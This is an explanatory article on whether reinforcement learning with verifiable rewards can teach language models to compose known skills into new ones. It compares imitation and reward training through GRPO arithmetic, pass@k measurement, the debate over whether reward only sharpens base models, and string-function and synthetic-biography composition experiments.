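# Can reinforcement learning on final answers teach a model steps that imitation of worked solutions does not?

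## Training by imitation and training by reward

A large language model first learns by predicting text from a very large collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and work through problems that take several steps. The two broad ways to train it on such problems are imitation, in which the model copies worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own attempts and a program rewards those with the right final answer.

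In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) call training by reward a key driver of recent successes, but add that it remains unclear which multi-step problems a model can learn from feedback on the outcome alone. Their doubt is reasonable, because a worked solution shows every step, while a right-or-wrong verdict on the answer carries at most one bit of information per attempt. Still, in some experiments, training by reward reportedly lets a model rearrange familiar steps into new solutions where imitation fails.

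### Traces and the string-function task

A trace is the series of written steps between a problem and its final answer, produced by a model or shown to it by a trainer. Traces for ordinary mathematics problems are hard to study because the steps are hard to separate and similar problems may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task to avoid these difficulties. The task is built from 25 short Python functions with meaningless names, such as func_2 and func_14, each of which transforms a string in a fixed way. The model receives an expression and an input string, but not the functions' code, and has to predict the output.

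Each function is an atomic skill, meaning a single operation that the experiment treats as indivisible. Nesting functions, as in f(g(x)), gives a composition, and the number of functions in the chain is its depth. The innermost function acts first. One of the depth-3 problems is func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). Here func_2 deletes vowels, func_14 doubles every character, and func_10 puts the characters alternately in lower and upper case. Reduced to its essentials, a correct trace reads:

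```
func_2("htoek")   = "htk"
func_14("htk")    = "hhttkk"
func_10("hhttkk") = "hHtTkK"
```

This is a compound trace: it solves a composition, so each atomic skill appears only in the company of others.

Actual traces are messier. In one that Yuan and colleagues print, the model doubles the letters of "htoek" without first deleting the vowels, alternates the case of the result, and then rechecks its work several times before answering "hHtTkK". On the same problem, a differently trained model deletes the vowels correctly but skips func_14 and answers "hTk". A check of the final answer passes the whole first trace, including its detours, and fails the whole second trace, including its correct first step.

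### Copying worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict worked solutions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that appears in the solution. Every token counts equally, so the tokens in a crucial step get the same weight as those in a filler phrase.

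The traces need not come from a person. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the trainer samples several traces per problem from a model, discards those with wrong final answers, and trains on the rest as in SFT. Yuan and colleagues used RFT to teach the single functions before any composition. They sampled ten responses to each of 50,000 single-function problems while the prompt still showed the function's code. They dropped the problems that the model always solved, kept the correct responses to the rest, and deleted the code from the prompts. That left about 116,000 training examples, from which the model had to learn, without seeing the code, that func_2 deletes vowels.

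The boundary between SFT and RFT is not sharp in practice. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reuses 24 of these functions and calls its first training stage SFT, but the traces in that stage are also sampled responses that passed a check of the final answer. The term "SFT" describes how the model learns from a trace, not who wrote it.

### Rewarding the final answer

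In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts, called rollouts, each rollout receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the output to set the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is outcome-only because it depends on the final answer, not on whether the steps are valid.

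A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without that network and compares attempts at the same problem with each other:

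1. Sample a group of G rollouts for one problem.
2. Score each rollout, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Compute the advantage of each rollout: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Raise the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage, and lower it where the advantage is negative, in proportion to its size.

The full algorithm also caps how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in one update, and its standard form penalises drift from a fixed reference model.

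If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the two successes together have as much weight as the six failures. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that, in general, with n successes among G rollouts, each success has an advantage of +√((G − n)/n) and each failure has −√(n/(G − n)).

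These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by G. Dividing by G − 1 instead would give +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, notes that the estimate depends on this convention. The formula also gives rare outcomes advantages of larger magnitude. With 1 success in 8 attempts, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With 7 successes in 8, the one failure gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's biases that problems produce larger advantages when nearly all attempts have the same outcome.

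Now suppose all 8 attempts fail. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all 8 succeed, so a problem starts to contribute only when the model solves it some of the time. Yuan and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both filter out groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds during training.

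With an outcome-only reward, all tokens of a rollout share one advantage. If the "hTk" attempt were one of the six failures above, its correct deletion of the vowels would receive −0.58, like the rest of the attempt. Training can separate good steps from bad ones only by comparing many rollouts.

### On-policy training without reinforcement learning

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that produces the attempts. Training is on-policy when the attempts come from the current version of the model. This is a matter of degree, since attempts sampled before an update come from an older version. Yuan and colleagues keep their reinforcement learning strictly on-policy by sampling 16 attempts for each of 16 problems, updating the model once, and then sampling again.

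GRPO is usually on-policy or close to it, but "on-policy" is not a synonym for "reinforcement learning", because imitation can be on-policy too. *DeepSeekMath* tests one such method, Online RFT, which draws samples from the current model and trains it to imitate the correct ones. Single-round RFT takes its samples from the model as it was before RFT began. The iterated RFT of Yuan and colleagues is in between, since the model produced by each round generates the traces for the next.

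| Method | Source of the traces | Wrong attempts | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person, another model or earlier samples | Normally absent | 1 |
| RFT, one round | The model before this training | Discarded | 1 |
| RFT, iterated | The model at the start of each round | Discarded | 1 |
| Online RFT | The current model | Discarded | 1 |
| GRPO, outcome-only | The current model | Made less likely | The rollout's advantage |

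Abdulsalam and colleagues keep their versions of RFT and GRPO as similar as they can. Both use the same problems, group size, optimizer and penalty for drift, and both sample from the model during training. They differ in that RFT discards failed attempts, while GRPO lowers their probability, and in that RFT updates the model by supervised prediction. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, on-policy RFT would move the model in the same direction as the simplest form of reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward. The methods differ in practice because real training uses small groups and many sizeable updates. So when GRPO outperforms an on-policy RFT baseline, the gap cannot be explained by the model learning from its own attempts, because the baseline did that too.

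### Measuring success over several attempts

Accuracy on one attempt does not separate a model that never finds a solution from one that finds it rarely. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems. The model solved 28.8% of them when given one attempt per problem and 70.2% when given 100.

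Drawing exactly k samples and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct attempt. With 10 samples, 1 of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 subsets, of which C(9, 5) = 126 miss the correct sample. The estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

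The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵, which uses the observed success rate of 0.1, is biased and gives too low a result on average. Here it gives 0.41. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the unbiased formula requires independent samples from the model and an n reasonably large relative to k for the estimate to be stable. The example above illustrates the arithmetic, but its n is only twice k, which is too small for a good measurement. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

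Pass@k also describes how often GRPO gets a training signal, because the chance that a group of 8 rollouts contains at least one success is pass@8. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about one group in 125 (0.8%) will include a success, and the rest will give no signal.

Comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement learning requires identifying the starting model, meaning the model when reinforcement learning begins. This is often not a base model. Yuan and colleagues take Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model that had already had instruction training, and train it with RFT on single functions before reinforcement learning. Kong and colleagues first train the same Llama model on compound traces.

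### What is hidden in a hidden sub-step

Because the starting models differ, the two experiments can answer different questions. Yuan and colleagues trained every function alone before they trained any composition, so their model had practised func_2 by itself but lacked practice in combining functions. In their central experiment, Kong and colleagues left out the practice on single functions. Their SFT and reinforcement-learning stages both used only compositions of depth 3, such as f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). They then tested the model on single functions and on unseen compositions at depths from 2 to 8.

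In that design, func_2 is a hidden sub-step, meaning a step that occurs inside compound traces but that the model never trains on alone or in the new context where it later needs it. The trace may still include the intermediate string "htk", and even a statement that func_2 deletes vowels. The model could presumably delete vowels from a string before any of this training, but it has not practiced recalling that operation from the name func_2 outside the familiar chains.

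Three functions applied in turn to an input x give the strings y₁ = f₁(x), y₂ = f₂(y₁) and y₃ = f₃(y₂). The checking program compares only the model's y₃ with the correct output, so the model gets no direct reward for y₁ or y₂. No labels mark which part of a trace belongs to which function, and the prompts never include the functions' code.

Reinforcement learning here follows SFT instead of replacing it, which limits the design to comparing a model that has only copied compound traces with the same model after further training by reward. The two questions are whether outcome-only training makes hidden sub-steps reusable where SFT does not and, if it does, why.

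## The view that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

On the sharpening view, RLVR improves a model only by raising the probability of correct solutions that it could already produce. For example, a model that solved a problem once in 200 attempts before training might solve it in half of its attempts afterwards. It would be far more useful, but it would not have gained a solution that it lacked. If this view is right, training by reward can make a hidden sub-step reusable only if the model could sometimes reuse it before.

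The main empirical case for this view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In the slides for their conference talk, they use AlphaGo as their standard, a Go-playing program known for finding a new strategy by itself with its 37th move in one game. They say that current open-source RLVR may not have given language models such a moment. They do not dispute RLVR's practical value, which they attribute to models needing fewer samples to reach a correct answer.

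### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues took four base models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained by GRPO, with a reward only for correct answers, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and high-school competition problems from MATH. The researchers also tested two RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, that do well on AIME24, the 2024 round of a hard American mathematics contest. For programming and for problems with images, the starting models had already received instruction training or training on another model's traces, so they were not base models.

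Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. The number of attempts, k, went up to 128 on the easier mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest. The RLVR model was ahead everywhere with one attempt, but the base model caught up and then usually went ahead when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME24, the two specialised RLVR models started nearly 30% ahead but lost the lead as k increased.

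A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. At k = 256, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model stays at 50%.

The lists of solved problems are consistent with this view. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a subset of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

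Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, on 2,000 problems from the competition-level benchmark Omni-MATH, and measured the model at several points in training.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| GRPO, step 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
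| GRPO, step 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

At step 150, pass@1 had more than doubled on all three sets, while pass@256 had changed by at most one point, with a rise on MATH500. Most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, so overfitting to a small training set may explain part of the narrowing. The claim that base models always overtake RL-trained ones is also slightly too strong for these runs, because one of the six RLVR algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, Reinforce++, ended 0.5 or 0.6 points above the base model at k = 256 on all three sets. Gaps that small are hardly evidence of a new ability, but they don't show a narrowing either.

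Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved the trained model's pass@k. So did sampling that model at a higher temperature (a setting that makes its choices more random) until its output was as varied as the base model's. With either change, the base model still scored higher at large k, so loss of variety explains only part of its advantage.

### Were the base models' solutions valid?

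When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts.

On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of its problems and the RLVR model for 23. The AIME24 check excluded problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, leaving 18 of 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid trace for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. On the visual problems, both scored 7 of 8. In programming, passing all the unit tests by luck is nearly impossible, and the curves there look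 the same. The samples are small, but guessing does not seem to favour the base model.

The second check, which is weaker, uses *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME24 problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses each from the base and RLVR models and computed the perplexity of the RLVR responses under the base model. It was lower than for many of the base model's own responses, from which they conclude that the reasoning paths were already in the base model.

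Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare but decisive step. If the base model would choose one crucial token in a 1,000-token trace only once in a million times, the average surprise per token is just ln(1,000,000)/1,000 ≈ 0.014 higher than if that token were certain, and the perplexity is 1.4% higher. Low perplexity therefore shows that the RLVR model writes the way the base model does, but not that the base model would find the whole solution in any practical number of samples.

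### Imitating a stronger model gives a different result

Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model imitates traces from a stronger one. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained with RLVR and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the long traces of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k.

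Distillation is a form of SFT, so in this comparison imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve, and training by reward did not. The string-function experiments test for the opposite result. The two results are compatible because R1's traces contain information from outside the student model. Yue and colleagues compare reward training with imitation of new traces from a better teacher, not with further imitation of traces the student already has.

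Their explanation for the limit starts from the size of the search space. There are so many possible token sequences that a language model starting from random output would hardly ever get a reward. Pretraining makes success possible by guiding the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it already does. Attempts that stray further are mostly nonsense and get no reward.

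### The support argument

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to problem x, and π(y|x) the probability after RLVR. A model's support on the problem is the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero. The theorem states that the support of π lies within the support of q. The proof goes update by update:

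1. Training begins with π = q, so the two supports are equal.
2. GRPO and similar methods compute each update from responses that the current model has sampled.
3. The model never samples a response with probability zero, so that response contributes nothing to the update.
4. Its probability is therefore still zero after the update, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

Language models, however, never give a string a probability of exactly zero. They turn a score for each possible token into a probability with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The result is always positive, and so is the product of these probabilities along any string, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Every correct string is therefore in the support from the start, and the theorem rules none out. Their corollary that RLVR cannot beat the base model's pass@k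 as k grows without limit also rules nothing out. For any success rate p above zero, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to 1 for both models.

The argument becomes convincing when the probability threshold is a small number instead of zero. The *effective support* is then the set of correct responses with a probability above some ε, for which Wu and colleagues suggest values such as 1 in 10,000. If training makes 80 attempts at a problem, a solution with that probability has only a 0.8% chance of appearing at least once, so in practice it is almost as unavailable as a solution with zero probability. A solution with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 55% chance.

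But step 4 no longer follows. An update changes parameters that all responses share, so the probability of a response can rise even if the model has never sampled it. For example, a success on one chain with func_2 can make the model more likely to delete vowels in a chain that it has never completed correctly. The proof would still apply if the model stored a separate number for each response, like a lookup table.

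Wu and colleagues offer a second theorem for the case without zeros. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the current model is within a KL divergence of δ from the starting model, then after one more update a response that began with a probability of at most τ has a probability of at most

γ + (1 − γ) · e^β · (τ + √(2δ)),

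where γ is the share of deliberate exploration and β the strength of the reward. They conclude that rare responses remain negligible. The bound itself is much looser than that. With no exploration, β = 1, τ = 0.0001 and a small δ of 0.01, it comes to 2.718 × (0.0001 + 0.1414) ≈ 0.38. A response could go from 1 in 10,000 to 38% without breaking it. Many RLVR recipes also drop the KL penalty altogether, as Yue and colleagues did in their own runs.

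In their description of ideal sharpening, training would maximise reward while staying as close as possible to q. The new probability of each response would then be proportional to q(y|x) · e^(βR), where R is the 0-or-1 reward. The probability of every correct response would grow by the same factor, so the correct responses would stay in the same order relative to one another. If they start with a combined probability of 1% and e^β is 99, they end at 50%.

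Wu and colleagues prove in a later appendix that pass@k cannot fall for any k under this ideal reweighting. So when the curves cross because a trained model has lost problems that its base model could solve, something other than ideal sharpening has happened. Perhaps small groups of rollouts missed the rarer correct solutions, or learning to solve one problem made the model worse at another. If real training can depart from the ideal in ways that lose solutions, mathematics alone does not rule out departures that add some.

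Measurements suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) more often causes a model to stop solving a problem than to start solving one. Wu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, with 8,192 samples per problem. After prolonged RLVR, the model no longer solved 48 problems that it had solved before, and it solved 3 that it had not.

### What reward amplifies when the pretraining data is known

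Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data the Qwen models were pretrained on, so it is hard to say what RLVR could have drawn on. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open data. The data included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognisable formats: TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, which use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2, which uses ordinary language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, mostly using Proximal Policy Optimization, and tracked which format the answers took.

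Within the first pass over the training problems, the models came to use one format almost exclusively, and first-attempt accuracy rose most during the same period. In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets, pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

Reinforcement learning did not always favour the format that was most common at the start. One small model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but ended up writing almost only TinyGSM code, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model shifted to the OpenMathInstruct1 style instead, even though its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate at the start, and its final accuracy was lower. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets shifted to ordinary language, which was initially its rarest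 format. So reinforcement learning does more than amplify the model's most common format, but in each case the format it favoured came from pretraining.

Some of their results are harder to attribute to format. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone, one 1-billion-parameter model went from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The models that gained most had seen MATH-like problems in pretraining, while a model whose only worked solutions were TinyGSM's grade-school ones went from 4.8% to 9.6%. This is consistent with reinforcement learning amplifying existing skills, but it also means that what it strengthens on one set of problems can carry over to another.

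Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, tried to identify which part of a solution improves. They trained three Qwen2.5-Instruct models with GRPO on MATH and drew 64 attempts per test problem at a range of temperatures. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy depended heavily on temperature before training and hardly at all afterwards. Gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, peaking at about 45 points on training problems that the model had solved 40% of the time and about 35 points on test problems that it had solved 60% of the time. Of the problems that it had never solved before training, it afterwards solved two in the part of the training set that they examined and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this a "coverage wall".

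They then assessed planning and execution separately. They used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to reduce each reference solution to its key steps and check whether an attempt contained all of them. If it did, they used the same model to check whether the attempt carried out those steps correctly. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, produced a valid plan for most problems but often made mistakes in carrying it out. GRPO improved execution at all three sizes and had a smaller effect on planning. It mainly corrected elementary slips, not errors in high-school mathematics.

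Part of this difference may come from the test. If most plans are already valid, planning has little room to improve, and Qin and colleagues expect planning to be much harder in advanced competition problems. The string-function task requires almost no planning, because the expression func_10(func_14(func_2(x))) already contains the plan. The model only has to recall each function and apply it correctly to the output of the one before, so more reliable execution could be enough. Qin and colleagues also built an artificial task in which reinforcement learning could get past the wall when the model explored new actions and applied them to problems with a similar structure.

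### Looking inside a small model during training

All of this evidence comes from models' outputs. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) also examines internal activations. It uses 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of RLVR training. On GSM8K, first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, had found that RLVR narrowed the range of problems larger models could solve.

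Bangera and Gupta then planted arithmetic mistakes in correct traces, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's activations whether a trace contained a mistake. They scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a spread no larger than the measurement error, and scores for the other two kinds of mistake were equally flat. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but near chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its internal representation of mistakes.

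The coverage result is a rise from 121 to 124 problems solved at pass@256, out of 128. Even if the model lost none of the problems it had already solved, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Only seven problems were unsolved at the first checkpoint, so the benchmark could not have shown a large expansion. That checkpoint was also 200 steps into RLVR, so the comparison misses the earliest changes.

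The flat probe results have a similar limit. In a follow-up with more data, a probe at the model's best layer scored about 0.98 throughout, so a sharper representation could hardly have raised the score. And recognising a planted mistake in grade-school arithmetic differs from recalling an operation in a new context. The study does show that RLVR can raise first-attempt accuracy a little without visible narrowing, in one small model on a benchmark it had nearly saturated. Bangera and Gupta also limit their claim to one model and one task. Testing whether RLVR can build a missing skill requires tasks where the starting model fails.

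### What sharpening predicts for hidden sub-steps

In the central experiment of Kong and colleagues, a model first learns to imitate traces of three-function chains and then trains by reward on such chains. If reward only sharpens what the model can already do, the imitation-trained model should sometimes get func_2 right on its own, and with enough samples it should match the reward-trained model on single functions and new chains. Reward should add nothing on problems that the imitation-trained model practically never solves. Training that model further on its own correct attempts should work about as well as GRPO, provided the samples include the rarer solutions.

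These predictions depend on what training sharpens. Suppose that after imitating worked solutions, the model applies each function correctly 20% of the time, independently of the others. It solves a chain of three functions in 0.2³ = 0.8% of attempts, which is enough for an occasional reward. It solves a chain of eight in only 0.2⁸ of attempts, or about 1 in 390,000, so even a set of 1,024 attempts would include a correct one only 0.3% of the time. If training on chains of three raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves 73% of those chains and 43% of the chains of eight.

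By the pass@k test on chains of eight, that model has gained a new ability, since its solutions were far outside the starting model's effective support, even though the starting model could already perform every step. A defender of sharpening can accept this result by applying the view to steps instead of whole solutions. Yue and colleagues come close to this when they list training that gradually composes "meta-skills" among the possible ways past the current limit. But the view then no longer predicts that a base model will catch up on long problems, only that the starting model, given func_2 alone and enough attempts, will sometimes delete the vowels.

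## The view that reinforcement learning combines known skills into new ones

On the composition view, a model that can apply func_2 and func_14 separately can learn from final-answer rewards to apply one to the output of the other, even if it hardly ever managed this before. It can then do the same with other functions and in longer chains. Yuan and colleagues, who make the main case for this view, call a skill new if it lets a model solve problems it previously could not by systematically combining abilities it already had. The two views disagree about whether a model has to learn to combine these abilities or does so automatically once it can perform each step reliably enough.

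### Practice on single functions does not teach composition

Yuan and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 string functions one at a time, then split the functions into two groups. In the next stage, they trained the model only on functions from one group and tested it only on functions from the other. The model therefore knew every function in the test problems but had never practised composing any of them.

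In this stage, three models started from the same base and trained with a variant of GRPO that rewarded only the correct final string. One trained on 50,000 single-function problems, another on 50,000 compositions of two functions, and the third on an even mix. The test had 256 problems at each depth from 1 to 8.

Training on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%. If combining functions added no difficulty, the model would solve about 0.9² = 81% of depth-2 problems, which combine two functions. It solved fewer than 25%, and almost none at depth 3 or beyond. Training that included depth-2 problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at depth 3 and from 1% to 15% at depth 4, although no training problem had more than two functions.

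This is strong evidence that making single functions more reliable isn't enough. It doesn't rule out sharpening altogether, because the starting model must have solved some depth-2 problems for training to have any successes to reward. Perhaps training amplified a rare habit of working through an expression from the inside out. But the habit carried over to functions the model had never composed during training, so training did more than make particular solutions more likely.

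The ability also weakens quickly as depth increases. The model trained only on depth 2 solved 64% of depth-2 problems, which is what two independent steps with 80% accuracy would give. Three such steps would give 51%, but the model solved 27% of depth-3 problems. Some of the drop may occur because several functions double, mirror or repeat their input, which leaves a longer string for the next step.

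### How strong was the imitation baseline?

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on the depth-2 problems with iterated RFT, from the same starting point. Over six rounds, it reached only 15% on new depth-2 problems and never more than 2.6% at depth 3.

The comparison depends on how strong the RFT baseline is, and the RFT model probably didn't lack samples. In each round, the researchers filtered the latest model's attempts as they had in the first stage. If they again sampled ten attempts per problem, each round began with 500,000 attempts. The reinforcement-learning run shown in their results used about 154,000 in total, from about 600 steps with 256 attempts each.

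The RFT run may have done worse because of its settings. Its learning rate was the same as in the first stage and 20 times that of the reinforcement-learning run, and the appendix describes no search for a better one. It also trained on traces from a model that was bad at composing skills. The result shows that this form of RFT fails, but not that imitation in general does. RFT falls short partly because of how it uses the model's own attempts.

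### Deep problems and changed errors

To see what had changed, Yuan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify responses to depth-3 problems. For the starting model, the RFT model and the model rewarded on single functions, more than half of the responses ignored the composition, and more than 35% misread its structure.

A depth-2 problem illustrates the first kind of error. The model had to interlace "vptqj" with "nar", remove the vowels from "xbh", and join the two results, which gives "vnpatrqjxbh". An RFT-trained model made a small mistake interlacing the first two strings, then stopped. The model rewarded on depth-2 problems gave the full answer.

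At depth 3, that model never ignored the composition. It answered correctly 28% of the time, and its most common error, at 55%, was getting a single function wrong. The increase in such errors comes partly from how errors are classified, since these are counted only when the model has handled the composition correctly, which weaker models seldom did.

The pass@k results also depend on depth. At depths 1 and 2, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. At depth 5, the model trained on the mix of depths 1 and 2 led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such gains don't show up on ordinary benchmarks because these mix easy and hard problems, and base models already solve most of the problems when given many attempts.

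A widening gap doesn't prove that the model learned to compose, since small improvements in each step multiply over a long chain. For comparison, the model rewarded on single functions also became more reliable at single steps, but its pass@k stayed close to the starting model's at almost every depth.

### The single skills may have to come first

In the string experiment, the model learned the single functions before any composition, so the experiment can't show whether that order matters. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) varied what the model learned before reinforcement learning. They generated biographies of invented people, with 39 kinds of relation such as spouse, boss and roommate, and trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer questions about these people.

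The questions required two skills. In parametric reasoning, the model recalls facts that it learned in training, and in contextual reasoning it uses new facts from the prompt. In *From Atomic to Composite*, the project page for an earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a chained question that asks for the phone number of the boss of Justin Martinez's roommate. The model has to identify the roommate, then the boss, then the number. A composite question requires both skills because some links of such a chain are in the model's memory and others are in the prompt.

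Cheng and colleagues tested three levels of novelty. The easiest questions used a sequence of relations (a path) from training, but with different people. Harder ones used new paths made of relations from training questions. The hardest used at least one relation that had never appeared in a training question. The table gives percentage accuracy on composite questions.

| Training | Known path | New path, known relations | Path with a new relation |
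|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on composite questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| SFT on the two single skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, both on single skills | 28.4 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| SFT on single skills, then reinforcement learning on composite questions | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| SFT on single skills and composite questions together | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

The abstract reports 90% on seen facts and paths and 18% on novel ones, but the 18% applies only to paths with a new relation. SFT reached 76% on new paths made of known relations, so it had learned to recombine relations to a considerable extent. It failed to fit an unfamiliar relation into a chain.

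Reinforcement learning on 12,800 composite questions helped most with that problem, provided the model had already learned both single skills. Models that had learned only one skill gained little. So did models that had started with a small number of composite questions, even though they were about as accurate before reinforcement learning as the model with both skills. In three repeated runs, the model that started with single skills averaged 48.8% on paths with a new relation, compared with 31.5% for one that started with composite questions. On new paths made of known relations, the two scored about the same, 66.3% and 67.5%.

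In a replication with Llama-3.2-1B, the model that learned the single skills first again did better on new relations, scoring 36.9% against 17.1%. The model that began with composite questions did better on the other two levels, by 9 points on known paths and 13 on new paths. Learning the single skills first is therefore a condition for generalising to new relations, but not for every gain from reinforcement learning.

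The last row of the table counts against the stronger claim that only reward can join the skills. SFT on a mix of single-skill and composite questions came within 8 points of reinforcement learning on new relations and beat it on the other two levels. Cheng and colleagues reply that it is hard to obtain enough good composite examples and mix them in properly. This is a practical argument for reinforcement learning, and it does not settle how much imitation could teach with the right data.

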